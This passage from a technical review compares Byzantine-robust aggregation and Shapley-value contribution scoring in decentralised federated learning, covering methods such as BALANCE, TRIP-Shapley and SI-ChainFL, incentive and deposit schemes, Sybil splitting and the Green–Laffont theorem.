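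3. For each neighbour, it divides the others into two groups by their distance from that neighbour, and picks the group whose models are more similar to its own. The neighbour's total distance from this group becomes its divergence.
4. It divides everyone into two groups by divergence, again picks the group more similar to its own model, and averages that group.

Because the node chooses by similarity to its own model instead of by group size, it can choose a minority group. In experiments with ten nodes, 60 per cent of them malicious by default, DFL-Dual reached 49.1 to 49.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three untargeted attacks, while plain averaging reached 50.0 per cent without an attack. MultiKrum's accuracy fell to between 10 and 25 per cent. Under three backdoor attacks, DFL-Dual held the success rate below 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. It also kept the rate low on MNIST with 80 per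 cent of nodes malicious, though the two honest nodes were connected to each other.

Removing the dummy datasets raised the success rate of one backdoor attack on MNIST from 0.55 to 95.76 per cent, and removing the comparison with the node's own model raised that of another from 0.50 to 95.23 per cent. The reconstruction takes a lot of computation because the node has to solve an optimisation problem for every neighbour in every round. Sun and colleagues offer no convergence theorem. They argue that the dummy images reveal nothing private because they look unrecognisable, but they do not prove it.

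The third method comes closest to contribution scoring. In *TrustGraph-DFL* (2026), each node sets aside 10 per cent of its data and computes the direction that would most quickly reduce its loss on that data. A neighbour's score is the cosine similarity between its update and this direction. The node sets negative scores to zero, divides half of the aggregation weight among its neighbours in proportion to their scores, and keeps the other half for its own model.

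The method's cosine scores are proportional to first-order Shapley values if the node scales all updates to the same length and gives them equal fixed weights, although the method is not presented as a game. This is because the first-order shortcut scores an update by its dot product with the same direction that the cosine uses. The method therefore applies the proportional rule to first-order Shapley values, which requires one extra gradient per round and one dot product per neighbour.

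However, the node averages the neighbours' models without rescaling them, so an oversized update with a slightly positive cosine still gets weight. The experiments did not test this case. Their model-poisoning attack multiplied the honest average by −10, which produces a negative cosine, so the node rejects the update immediately.

There are also reasons to doubt the reported results. The experiments divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images among 20 nodes, 30 per cent of them malicious. When the attackers swapped the labels of two classes, *TrustGraph-DFL* reports 91.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 for BALANCE and 45.1 for plain averaging. Accuracy above 90 per cent is high for a network with two convolutional layers trained on so few images. Confusing two of the ten classes should lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points at most, yet plain averaging reportedly lost more than twice that.

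### How the two families compare

The table sets the methods side by side. HadAGG, ROSS and FORCE are absent for lack of comparable figures.

| Method | Setting | Reference for judging updates | Guarantee | Main cost per round | Largest attacker share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | Server | Test data | Error of sampled scores only | Many model tests | About 50% |
| Secure-CHG | Server | Average of all clients | Weights are non-negative and sum to one | One formula per client, plus filters | 20% |
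| BALANCE | No server | Node's own model | Convergence under attack | One distance per neighbour | 80% |
| DFL-Dual | No server | Node's own model | None | One reconstruction per neighbour | 80% |
| *TrustGraph-DFL* | No server | Node's own validation data | None | One gradient, one dot product per neighbour | 50% |

The guarantee for Secure-CHG is weak. Che and colleagues point out that its weights keep the combined update within the range of the clients' updates, but that range includes whatever the attackers sent, and a plain average also stays within it. BALANCE is the only one of the five methods with a proof that training converges under attack.

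The attacker shares are not directly comparable because the tests used different attacks, datasets and networks. The share of attackers in the whole network is also a poor guide to their share among any one node's neighbours.

None of these studies tests Shapley-based weighting against BALANCE or DFL-Dual in the same network. Fang and colleagues compared BALANCE with eight other defences, none of which uses Shapley values. The most similar to Shapley-based weighting is UBAR, in which a node shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own and then keeps those whose models have a low enough loss on its own data. That check scores each model separately, so it doesn't account for overlap between neighbours. Otmani and colleagues and Che and colleagues compared their methods only with methods that use a server. The comparison between BALANCE and *TrustGraph-DFL* comes closest to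 a direct test, but its implausible figures make it poor evidence.

Without such a test, there is no good reason to choose contribution weighting over BALANCE if the only aim is to keep out destructive updates. BALANCE needs less computation, is supported by a proof and requires no validation data. Scores are worth computing when a node also needs to know which acceptable neighbours help it most, or has to reward them.

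The two approaches can also work in sequence. A distance check first removes oversized updates, which mislead first-order scores, and leaves fewer coalitions to test. The node then scores the remaining neighbours on its own data and weights them in proportion to their scores. Secure-CHG's results on CIFAR-10 support combining a filter with scores, but its results on steel defects are a reason to test the chosen filter and scoring method together before relying on them.

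## Tracking contributions across a network without a server

A node can weight its neighbours' updates using only its own scores. But paying a participant, or removing one from the whole network, requires a score for that participant's effect on every model, including the models of nodes it never exchanged updates with directly. A server can sum a client's scores across rounds because every update goes into one shared model. In a decentralised network, each node scores only its neighbours, and an update may pass through several nodes before it reaches one whose model it improves.

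### Credit that goes to the messenger

Suppose A sends its model to B, and B sends its model to C. B and C each average their own model equally with the one they receive, while A receives nothing. Only A has useful data, and its training in round 1 adds 8 percentage points of accuracy. All other training adds nothing. If averaging two models simply averages their accuracies, the gains over the starting model are:

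| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

C's accuracy rises by 2 points in round 2, when B's improved model arrives. B is C's only neighbour, so C credits B with the whole gain, although B only passed on A's work. If A had sent a harmful update, C would likewise have blamed B, and cutting B off would have left the attacker in the network.

One way to track contributions is to trace every path that an update takes. DICE (Zhu et al., 2025) does this by estimating how the final models would change without a given node's update. The nodes must exchange vectors as large as the model for every path up to a set length. With four neighbours per node and paths of up to three links, they send 22 times as much data as in ordinary training.

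### How TRIP-Shapley passes credit on

Anada, Kaneko and colleagues avoid tracing paths in *TRIP-Shapley*, which had an earlier version called DFL-Shapley. Their method measures what each node's training added in the current round, then mixes the credit from earlier rounds in the same proportions as the models. Each round has five steps:

1. Every node trains, then sends its neighbours two models: the one it had before training and the one it has afterwards.
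2. Every node averages the trained models as usual.
3. Using both sets of models, the node computes a local contribution vector, which contains one score for itself and one for each neighbour.
4. It sends this vector to a coordinator. The coordinator knows who exchanged models with whom and with what weights, but it never receives a model.
5. For every node's model, the coordinator updates a list of how much each participant has contributed to it.

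Step 3 is a small Shapley game. Let $N_i^+$ be node $i$ together with its neighbours. For any coalition $S$ of these nodes, node $i$ builds the average it would have obtained if only the members of $S$ had trained in this round:

$$\theta_i(S)=\sum_{j\in S}a_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}+\sum_{j\in N_i^+\setminus S}a_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t}$$

The utility $v$ is this model's accuracy on a test set that all nodes share. In the standard form of the Shapley value, node $i$'s score for node $j$ is

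$$\psi_i^t(j)=\frac{1}{|N_i^+|}\sum_{S\subseteq N_i^+\setminus\{j\}}\frac{v(\theta_i(S\cup\{j\}))-v(\theta_i(S))}{\binom{|N_i^+|-1}{|S|}}$$

Comparing each node's models from before and after training prevents a node from getting credit for improvements it only passed on. In round 2 of the example, B's model is the same before and after training, so swapping one for the other changes nothing and C gives B a score of zero. A free-rider that honestly sends the same model twice also scores zero.

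The coordinator then combines old credit with new:

$$\phi_i^{t+1}=\sum_{j\in N_i^+}a_{ij}\,\phi_j^t+\psi_i^t$$

Here $\phi_i^t$ lists every participant's credit for node $i$'s model at the start of round $t$, with all entries zero before training. In the example, A has 8 points of credit for its own model and 4 for B's after round 1. Nobody's training adds anything in round 2, so only the first term matters. A's credit for B's model becomes half of 4 plus half of 8, which is 6 points. Its credit for C's model becomes half of the earlier 4 points for B's model, which is 2. A has all the credit for C's improvement, although C never received anything from A directly.

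The credits match the gains exactly only because this example assumes that a merged model's accuracy is the mean of the accuracies of the models merged. In real networks, averaging several models can produce one that is more or less accurate than that mean, and the recursion does not assign this difference to anyone. For example, if merging the old models lowers accuracy by 3 points, the coordinator still passes on all the old credit.

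The paper prints the Shapley formula without the factor $1/|N_i^+|$. The omission multiplies every score by the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. The ranking is unaffected if all neighbourhoods are the same size. But in a star of eight nodes, the hub's scores become eight times too large and the outer nodes' scores only twice too large, so the hub's scores count for four times as much as they should. In the chain, B would report 8 points for A instead of 4, and A would get 4 points of credit for C's model, which improved by only 2. Implementations should restore the factor.

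### False baselines and false reports

A node can inflate its score by sending a deliberately bad "before" model, so that its training seems to have achieved more, or by giving itself a high score in the vector it reports. *TRIP-Shapley* has a check for each.

To guard against false baselines, a node tests every "before" model it receives and substitutes its own if the received model is less accurate by more than a set margin. In the experiments the margin is zero, so honest nodes that start with less accurate models get too little credit. If a neighbour really improves from 60 to 66 per cent accuracy while the node's own model starts at 64, the node measures the improvement from 64 and credits the neighbour with roughly a third of its work. The check also misses smaller lies, because a dishonest neighbour that starts at 70 per cent can pretend to have started at 64 and still pass.

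Against false reports, the coordinator uses sparse outlier regression. It assumes that honest nodes report about the same value for any given node, and that only a few reports are false. It collects all the reported scores in a list $p$ and solves

$$\min_{x,\gamma}\ \|p-Ax-\gamma\|_2^2+\lambda\|\gamma\|_1$$

Here $x_j$ is the estimated true contribution of node $j$, the matrix $A$ matches each report to the node it concerns, and $\gamma$ contains a correction for each report. The last term penalises nonzero corrections, so most of them stay at zero. The coordinator alternates between averaging the corrected reports about each node and correcting any report that lies more than $\lambda/2$ from that average. Finally, it compares each node's vector with the estimates and replaces the whole vector if the distance exceeds a threshold.

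Suppose four neighbours report a contribution of 0.02 for a node that reports 0.52 for itself. With $\lambda=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the regression estimates 0.021, whereas a plain average would give 0.12. If three of the five reports were 0.52, the estimate would be about 0.517. The method therefore requires most of the nodes in every neighbourhood, counting the node at its centre, to be honest.

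This condition is strict enough to rule out any attackers in a star network. Each outer node's only neighbour is the hub, so an honest majority of the two requires both to be honest. In a line, each end node and its neighbour must be honest for the same reason.

Even honest reports can differ. The hub of an eight-node star typically gives each model a weight of 1/8, while an outer node gives its own model and the hub's a weight of 1/2 each. If an outer node's update would add 8 points at full weight, the hub reports about 1 point for it and the outer node about 4, and the coordinator has no third report to compare them with. Dividing each report by the aggregation weight before the check would make them comparable, though the recursion must still use the undivided scores. The printed formula happens to do this division when the weights in each neighbourhood are equal.

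### Tests against exact values

To obtain reference values, Anada and colleagues trained networks of eight nodes for ten rounds, once for every coalition. Nodes outside the coalition did no training but still passed models on, so the connections were the same in every run. The images came from CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. The shared test set had 500 images.

The first experiments used a star, a line, and two clusters joined by a single link, with similar data at every node. When DICE followed paths of only one link, its rank correlation with the exact values was near zero or negative. Longer paths improved the ranking in the line and the clusters, but the four-link version sent up to 51.5 times as much data as ordinary training. TRIP-Shapley sent at most twice as much as ordinary training, because of the second model. Compressing the difference between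 the two models to four bits per parameter reduced this to 1.13 times. TRIP-Shapley also produced better rankings than DICE versions that needed similar computation.

Other tests varied the data and gave every node four neighbours. On CIFAR-10, TRIP-Shapley's rank correlation was 0.95 when the nodes' datasets differed in size, 0.81 when they contained different classes, 0.71 when they were alike, and 0.52 when some nodes had wrong labels. Each result comes from a single run. With eight nodes, a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, arises by chance about one time in twenty, so only the first two results are clearly better than chance.

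On FashionMNIST with wrong labels, the correlation for TRIP-Shapley was exactly zero, whereas DICE reached 0.93 with one-link paths and 0.98 with three-link paths. This is the most worrying result for a defence, because data-poisoning attackers also produce wrong labels. In the same test, the cosine distance between TRIP-Shapley's scores and the exact ones was only 0.014. An earlier version of the work reported cosine distances of 0.007 to 0.244 for eight nodes. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because cosine distance changes very little when nearly equal scores are reordered. For example, the scores 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a distance of just 0.011 from the same scores in reverse.

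Exact values are impractical to compute for larger networks. With 25 nodes, Anada and colleagues estimated the reference values from only four random joining orders, and they treat the results as exploratory. TRIP-Shapley and its less resource-intensive variants ranked nodes best in a network of clusters. In a grid, and with noisy images or unequal datasets, three-link DICE did better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 compared with 0.14 to 0.35. In a test with 100 nodes, they stopped up to 50 from training. For most numbers of nodes stopped, accuracy fell furthest when the highest-scoring nodes were stopped and least when the lowest-scoring ones were, so the scores are informative at that scale.

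The attack tests used 25 nodes and CIFAR-10. In every round, dishonest nodes added 0.5 (50 percentage points of accuracy) either to their own scores alone or to one another's as well. They also added noise to their "before" models. With similar data at every node, this multiplied the attackers' total credit by up to 4.02 without the checks and by less than 2.22 with them. With one-link DICE, the factor was 8.13. With heterogeneous data, the factor reached 158.9 without the checks and was far lower with them.

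The coordinator caught every attacker when 3, 5 or 7 colluded, but it also overwrote an average of 7, 6 and 7 honest reports per round, respectively, or those of about a third of the honest nodes. Nobody has measured how much this distorts the honest nodes' scores. The attackers also lied by enormous margins, and the study leaves attackers that adapt to the checks for future work.

### What the method costs and whom it trusts

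A node with $m$ neighbours runs $m$ tests on their "before" models and $2^{m+1}$ tests on coalitions, because the node itself is one of the players. That makes

$$m+2^{m+1}$$

model evaluations per round: 36 for four neighbours and 2,058 for ten. If one test takes ten milliseconds, these take 0.4 and 21 seconds. Replacing the Shapley value with leave-one-out scores reduces the number to $2m+1$, or 9 and 21 tests. Monte Carlo sampling falls in between, at $m$ tests plus one for each coalition sampled. Both approximations improved the rankings in some of the 25-node tests and badly worsened them in others.

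The coordinator has to be honest in every round. The method also assumes that it can verify who exchanged models and with what weights, and that nodes aggregate by weighted average, which excludes the median and trimmed mean. A node could train on the shared test set to raise its score, as with a public validation set.

TRIP-Shapley's threat model excludes poisoned models and Sybil identities. The method protects its contribution records against false entries, but the network needs a separate defence against poisoned models. For this, a node can use any rule that rejects or down-weights harmful updates and produces a weighted average, because the recursion accepts weights that change from round to round.

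### Replacing the coordinator with a broadcast

A coordinator brings back a single point of failure, although it handles only scores. The nodes could do its job themselves if each received every contribution vector. They would all run the same outlier check and recursion, and arrive at the same credits.

When nodes send their vectors directly to everyone, a dishonest node can send different versions to different nodes. A Byzantine-tolerant broadcast prevents this by ensuring that either all honest nodes accept the same version or none accepts any. In the classic form, each node repeats to all the others what it received from the sender, and accepts a version only after enough of them confirm it. Without digital signatures, this works only if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine.

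The vectors are small, but the number of messages grows quickly with the number of nodes. With two rounds of confirmation, one report among $n$ nodes takes about $2n^2$ messages, so reports from all $n$ nodes take about $2n^3$. Each training round therefore takes about 31,000 messages for 25 nodes and two million for 100. Anada and colleagues chose a coordinator because they consider such agreement impractical in large networks.

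In sparse networks, messages must also travel through nodes that may alter them. Dolev proved in 1982 that a network without signatures can tolerate $f$ Byzantine nodes only if it stays connected after losing any $2f$ nodes. Removing two nodes can disconnect a ring, so a ring cannot tolerate even one attacker. Signatures relax this requirement, but broadcast only ensures that every node sees the same report. The report may still be false, and the outlier check still needs honest neighbours.

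### PoShapley-BCFL: whoever agrees first

A blockchain, a shared ledger that participants extend by agreed rules, can record both the updates and the scores. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PoShapley-BCFL*, turned the calculation of Shapley values into the contest that decides who writes the next block. The contest replaces the puzzles that Bitcoin's computers solve. Each round proceeds as follows:

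1. Every participant trains and posts its signed update to the ledger.
2. All participants estimate everyone's Shapley value in parallel, by drawing random joining orders and measuring the F1 score of the combined models.
3. After each order, a participant compares its estimates with a shared list that starts at zero. If no score differs by more than 0.01, the participant wins and proposes a block containing its estimates.
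4. Otherwise, a program on the ledger replaces each score on the list with the midpoint between the old score and the new estimate, and the participant draws another order.
5. The winner averages the updates with the highest scores, weighting them by score, and publishes the new model.

Every participant receives every update, so a participant that relays an update cannot take credit for another's work. The drawbacks are that every participant repeats the same evaluations and that the network trains a single global model, as it would with a server.

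The contest in step 3 rewards agreement rather than accuracy. Because the list starts at zero, a participant that submits zeros without calculating anything passes the comparison immediately. A participant can also inflate an ally's score by 0.5 by submitting the same false estimate repeatedly. Each failed attempt halves the gap between the estimate and the list, and the seventh attempt passes if nobody else submits in the meantime. The other participants must verify a block before accepting it, but the paper does not specify what they check. In a safe version, several of them would recompute the scores from random orders that the winner could not choose.

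The test also stops working for honest participants late in training, because their real contributions fall below 0.01 and the first rough estimate is accepted. Cheng and colleagues observe that contributions shrink as the model converges, and plan to adjust the threshold during training.

In tests on MNIST with ten participants, the system's estimates were closer to the exact Shapley values than those of two existing approximations on nearly every measure, probably because ten participants drew orders at the same time. With eight or more participants, the system was also faster than the approximation that evaluates every coalition.

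In the attack test, two of the ten participants sent random parameters. Weighting by score kept accuracy almost normal when the data were similar across participants, and slightly below normal when they were not. Weighting by dataset size did much worse. Sending random parameters is among the easiest attacks to detect, so the test shows only that the scores work in a simple case.

### SI-ChainFL: a vote by validators

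The railway system of Zhao and colleagues, published in March 2026, gives the scoring to appointed validators instead of to everyone. To save time, it scores participants with little effect on rare events in groups, much like the method in *Rewarding the Heroes*. On the railway data this took about an eighth of the time of ordinary random sampling. The scores then pass through a vote:

1. Each validator votes for or against every participant's update, and votes count in proportion to the validator's stake.
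2. The system multiplies a participant's votes by a function of its running Shapley score, and admits the update if the result reaches a set share of the total stake. A high score can therefore make up for missing votes.
3. The validators jointly sign the list of admitted updates, which goes on the ledger.
4. The system shortens any update above a maximum length, averages the admitted updates with weights based on their scores, and sends the new model only to the participants it admitted.

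The last step gives free-riders a reason to train, since those that fail the vote do not get the model. It could also cause honest participants to fail repeatedly, because one that fails a vote has to continue from an old model, so its next update is less useful and more likely to be rejected.

If malicious participants together have a weight of $\alpha$ and no update is longer than the limit $C$, they can move the average by at most $\alpha C$ in a round. The size of $\alpha$ depends on the scores, which the analysis assumes reflect true contributions.

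Most of the experiments had 100 participants and ten validators. When 90 per cent of participants trained on wrong labels, SI-ChainFL was 89.4 per cent accurate on the railway data, compared with 80.0 per cent for FLTrust and 75.3 per cent for RAGA, which uses a form of median. When 10 per cent of participants were malicious, several simpler methods did better than SI-ChainFL, so its advantage is under heavy attack.

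Some of the figures are hard to explain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.8 per cent when 10 per cent of participants were malicious and 65.3 per cent when 90 per cent were, although there were only ten honest participants to learn from in the second case. On MNIST and the railway data, accuracy was higher when 90 per cent of participants were malicious than when 50 per cent were.

Much of the protection comes from the validators' vote, as a further test of the scores with and without it showed. When 90 per cent of participants poisoned the railway data, accuracy was 2.2 per cent with no defence, 54.4 per cent with the scores alone and 89.4 per cent with both. When 10 per cent were malicious, accuracy was 75.0 per cent with no defence, slightly lower with the scores alone, at 71.9 per cent, and 90.9 per cent with both.

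The system's guarantee requires malicious validators to hold less than a third of the stake, and the validators need representative validation data. If ten validators with equal stakes were drawn at random from a population that is 90 per cent malicious, the probability that at most three were malicious would be about one in 110,000. The results at 90 per cent therefore assume either a separate group of trustworthy validators or scores good enough to find them.

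### Scoring updates that nobody may see

Scoring an update requires access to it, and an update can reveal the data behind it. Attackers have reconstructed training examples from gradients. TRIP-Shapley makes this reconstruction easier, because the difference between a node's two models is exactly what the node learned from its own data in that round. PoShapley-BCFL gives every update to every participant. SI-ChainFL adds random noise to updates before participants share them, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

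Secure aggregation hides individual updates without adding error to the result. Clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. If two clients have updates of 5 and 2, one adds 70 and the other subtracts 70. The server receives 75 and −68, neither of which reveals an update, and adds them to get 7. Because it can recover only the total, the server cannot compute the value of any smaller group of clients, so it cannot calculate the ordinary Shapley value.

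In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) let the server see the sums of updates from overlapping groups of clients. Their example has five clients in three groups: clients 1, 3 and 4; clients 2, 4 and 5; and clients 1, 4 and 5. The server tests each group's combined model. The likely attacker is client 3 if only the first group does badly, and client 5 if only the second and third do. Each client belongs to a different set of groups, but the server cannot isolate any one client's update by combining the three sums. Attackers are harder to identify when there are several. For example, clients 1 and 2 together would spoil all three groups, as client 4 would alone.

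Their best version turns the tests into scores by comparing each group with others in the same round and in neighbouring rounds. When one group improves the model more than another, its members gain points and the other group's members lose them. In experiments with 15 clients, up to seven were attackers that shifted all their labels by one class. After 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, the F1 score for finding the attackers was at least 0.97 when clients had similar data and between 0.72 and 0.88 when they did not. Cosine similarity, which needs the individual updates, scored between 0.38 and 0.74 when the data differed.

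The privacy protection weakens over time. The groups change from round to round, but near the end of training a client's model hardly changes at all. A server can then treat the sums from consecutive rounds as equations in the same unknown models and may be able to solve them. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach that reveals no group sums. Under secure aggregation, every client has the old model, the new model and its own update. It can add its update to the old model and subtract it from the new one, which gives two more models. The paper builds two scores from these.

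The first, Fair-Private, averages what a client adds alone and what it adds when it joins all the other clients. It then rescales these averages so that they sum to the total improvement. Each client must calculate and report its own figure, so a selfish client could inflate it.

The second, Everybody-Else, uses only the other clients' reports. Each client $j$ reports how much the group achieves beyond what $j$ achieves alone, and how much the group achieves without $j$. Client $i$'s score is the sum of the others' reports, again rescaled to the total. This is meant to make $i$'s contribution stand out, since $i$ belongs to every group that the others assess.

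It does not stand out by much. Suppose clients A, B and C contribute 0, 1 and 2 and do not affect one another. Everybody-Else gives A a score of 0.75, even though A contributes nothing. In general, if $N$ clients make separate contributions $v_i$ with a total of $V$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EE}(i)=\frac{(N-2)V+v_i}{(N-1)^2}$$

With ten clients, one that contributes nothing gets 9.9 per cent of the total score, and one that contributes everything gets 11.1 per cent. The ranking is right, but paying clients in proportion to these scores would give them all almost the same amount. The published comparisons with the Shapley value do not show this, because they first subtract the lowest score from all the others and rescale.

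Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call the score resistant to manipulation because no client reports on itself. They acknowledge that a client can lower the others' scores by reporting too little. What makes this serious is the rescaling, which hands the liar a larger share of a fixed total:

| Client | True contribution | Everybody-Else score | Score if A reports zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
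| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

A doubles its score and moves from last place to first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of the reports with a median or looking for anomalous reports, but they did not test either.

When clients report honestly, both scores rank them well. With nine clients on four image datasets, the scores' rank correlations with a round-by-round Shapley value were between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. With 15 clients, the scores' correlations fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. Each client needs only a few model tests, however many other clients there are.

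Both proposals rely on a server to collect the sums. In a decentralised network, each node could collect them for its own neighbours, but a sum over only a few neighbours does little to hide each one's update. If a node has two neighbours and sends them the sum of their updates so that they can compute scores, each can subtract its own update and recover the other's.

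## Paying participants by contribution

Aggregation weights protect the model, and rewards give participants a reason to work honestly. A reward can be money or access to a better model. SI-ChainFL, for example, withholds each new model from participants that fail its vote.

In a network without a server, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) can make the payments. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* gives the example of a contract that divides 100 tokens among the nodes whose updates improved validation accuracy by at least 2 per cent. Such a rule can influence any participant that values the tokens, but not a Byzantine node that gains more from ruining the model than the contract could pay.

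### When honest work pays

Let $R_h$ be the expected pay for an honest update, $R_f$ the expected pay for a faked one, and $c$ the cost of training for one round, including any loss of privacy. A self-interested node trains honestly if

$$R_h-R_f>c$$

Honest work must be more profitable than faking it. This is stricter than individual rationality, which *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines as participants not losing by joining. Suppose a scheme pays 10 tokens for every update that scores above a threshold. Honest updates pass 95 per cent of the time, and faked ones pass 40 per cent of the time because scores near zero are noisy. Honest work earns 9.5 tokens per update on average, and faking earns 4. If training costs 6 tokens, an honest node makes a profit of 3.5, but it would make 4 by faking. Honest work becomes more profitable than faking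 if the designer either raises the pay to 12 tokens or improves the scoring until only 20 per cent of faked updates pass.

Paying participants in proportion to measured improvement lowers their pay late in training, when contributions shrink but the cost of a round stays the same. Splitting a fixed sum each round according to relative contribution keeps the total pay from falling. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) uses a contest of this kind, run by a server. Clients share a total reward according to how much data they contribute and how accurately they warn of a poisoned global model, and they can opt out if the reward does not cover their costs.

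In the simplest such contest, $n$ identical participants compete for a total reward $R$, and each spends $R(n-1)/n^2$ on its contribution. With a reward of 100 tokens and ten participants, each spends 9 tokens and receives 10. The sponsor gets a lot of work for its money, but a participant with slightly higher costs has little reason to stay.

Withholding pay may not stop a node that profits from an attack, so some schemes also require a deposit. If the network detects an attack with probability $p$ and confiscates a deposit $D$, an attack that gains $G$ per round is unprofitable when

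$$pD>G$$

If an attack gains 20 tokens and has a 25 per cent chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 80 tokens to deter it. Attacking repeatedly does not help, because the network detects the attacker after four rounds on average, by which time the attacker has gained 80 tokens, less than the deposit.

False alarms make participation more expensive for honest nodes. An honest node with a 2 per cent chance of losing a deposit of 100 tokens loses an average of 2 tokens per round, and its pay has to cover that. The deterrent also weakens, since honest behaviour no longer guarantees the deposit's return. The condition becomes $(p-q)D>G$, where $q$ is the false-alarm rate, and the minimum deposit rises from 80 to 87 tokens. Nodes with rare data are likely to have the highest false-alarm rate, so a large deposit may drive away the participants that the network most needs.

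*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes this trade-off in its model of a federated platform, where each client maximises its rewards minus its costs, including sanctions. Weak sanctions permit harmful manipulation, while excessive ones discourage useful cooperation between clients. In the model, a small change in the strength of sanctions can also cause many clients to leave, because each departure makes others more likely.

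A deposit cannot deter an attack that the network cannot detect. Ordinary scoring has almost no chance of detecting a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Deposits also become impractically large when an attacker can gain a lot from outside the network. If a competitor would pay 10,000 tokens to ruin the model and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, every node, including the honest ones, would have to deposit more than 40,000 tokens.

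### Splitting one node into several

The Shapley value's axioms describe a fair division among a given set of players, but a participant may be able to change that set. Suppose two nodes hold the same data, worth 1 in total. Each gets 1/2. If one of them registers as $k$ identities, the game has $k+1$ interchangeable players and the splitter collects

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

Two identities earn it 2/3 and ten earn it 10/11, although it has contributed nothing new.

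*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that replication is a general weakness of the Shapley value. The paper assumes that a player adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it, and that a copy adds nothing once the original is present. Under these assumptions, a player's total Shapley value never falls as it adds copies, and it approaches the value the player would have alone. The first copy brings the largest gain.

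A player can raise its total payment by copying itself because the Shapley value gives uniform weight to coalition sizes. In an example from Han and colleagues, a player contributes 3 alone, 2 on average when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins two. Its Shapley value is the plain average, 2. If it makes one copy of itself, the weights change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined value of the player and its copy is 7/3. Only the first of the two to join earns anything, and it is likely to join when few other players are present.

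Other rules put less weight on small coalitions. Under the Banzhaf value, a player that adds one copy of itself receives the same total as before, and further copies reduce that total. Leave-one-out scoring pays nothing to any player that has a copy. Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight of coalitions smaller than about half the other players and keeps the ordinary Shapley weights for the rest. The rules pay the two nodes with identical data as follows, with the splitter's total first and the honest node's pay second.

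| Splitter's identities | Shapley | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/6 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 0 |

The three alternatives all have to give up efficiency. If a rule treats identical players equally and pays out the full value, each of the $k+1$ identities must receive $1/(k+1)$, so a node profits by splitting. Rescaling the scores to spend a fixed budget therefore restores the attack in full. With two identities, the Banzhaf payments of 1/2 to the splitting node and 1/4 to the other become 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling, the same as under the Shapley value. The proportional rule for aggregation weights also rescales the scores, so a node can gain influence by splitting too.

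These rules also cut the pay of honest nodes that hold similar data. If ten hospitals had identical records worth 1 in total, the Banzhaf value would give each 1/512, so all ten together would receive about 2 per cent of what the records are worth. Few would cover their costs, and all might leave, although the network needs one of them. Splitting can also reduce a rival's pay even when it earns the splitter nothing, as the honest node's Banzhaf payments in the table show.

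Han and colleagues' assumptions suit pooled data better than model updates. If a node averages the updates in each coalition equally, adding a copy changes the average and so can change the coalition's value. Malicious updates break the assumptions further, because their contributions can be negative. Slightly altered copies are less of a problem. If each adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a coalition that already contains another, altering $k$ copies raises the splitter's total by at most $k\varepsilon$ compared with exact copies.

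A non-refundable joining fee can make splitting unprofitable under the ordinary Shapley value. In the example, the second identity gains 1/6 of the data's value and later ones gain less, so a fee above that amount is enough. A refundable deposit is a weaker barrier. Hospitals and companies can prove who they are, which makes splitting easier to manage than in a network open to anonymous participants.

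### Truthful reports and a balanced budget

Some schemes ask participants to report their costs, or how much they value the finished model. The standard method for getting truthful reports is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It bases each participant's payment on how that participant affects the others instead of on its own report, so no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

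Suppose nodes A and B are deciding whether to fund a training run that costs 10 tokens. The model is worth 8 tokens to A and 7 to B, so they should go ahead. Under VCG, each node pays the cost minus the value that the other reports, so A pays 3 and B pays 2. A node can't lower its payment by understating its value, and doing so might cancel a run that it wants. But together the nodes pay only 5 tokens, so the other 5 must come from another source.

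In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no cleverer mechanism avoids this conflict in general. A mechanism cannot always choose the outcome with the greatest total benefit, make truthfulness each participant's best choice whatever the others do, and balance its budget exactly. The example is enough to show why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values that A and B place on the model, and let the total net benefit of the best decision be

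$$W(a,b)=\max(0,\;a+b-10)$$

Green and Laffont showed that a mechanism with the first two properties must give each node a net benefit of $W(a,b)$ plus a term that depends only on the other node's report. If the budget balances, the two net benefits add up to $W(a,b)$. It follows that $W(a,b)$ must be the sum of one term in $a$ and another in $b$, which would imply

$$W(8,7)+W(0,0)=W(8,0)+W(0,7)$$

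The left side is 5 and the right side is 0, so no such mechanism exists.

In this theorem, "efficient" means choosing the best outcome, whereas in the Shapley axioms it means paying out the full total. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a Shapley-based scheme that spends exactly its budget.

In a federated network, the theorem covers private costs and values that participants report, as in an auction for training work. It does not directly cover a score that a node measures from an update, where the hidden information is how much work the sender did. The theorem also assumes that participants value money linearly, which is doubtful when the reward is a better model. Its assumption that a wide range of values is possible is doubtful when training costs are already roughly known.

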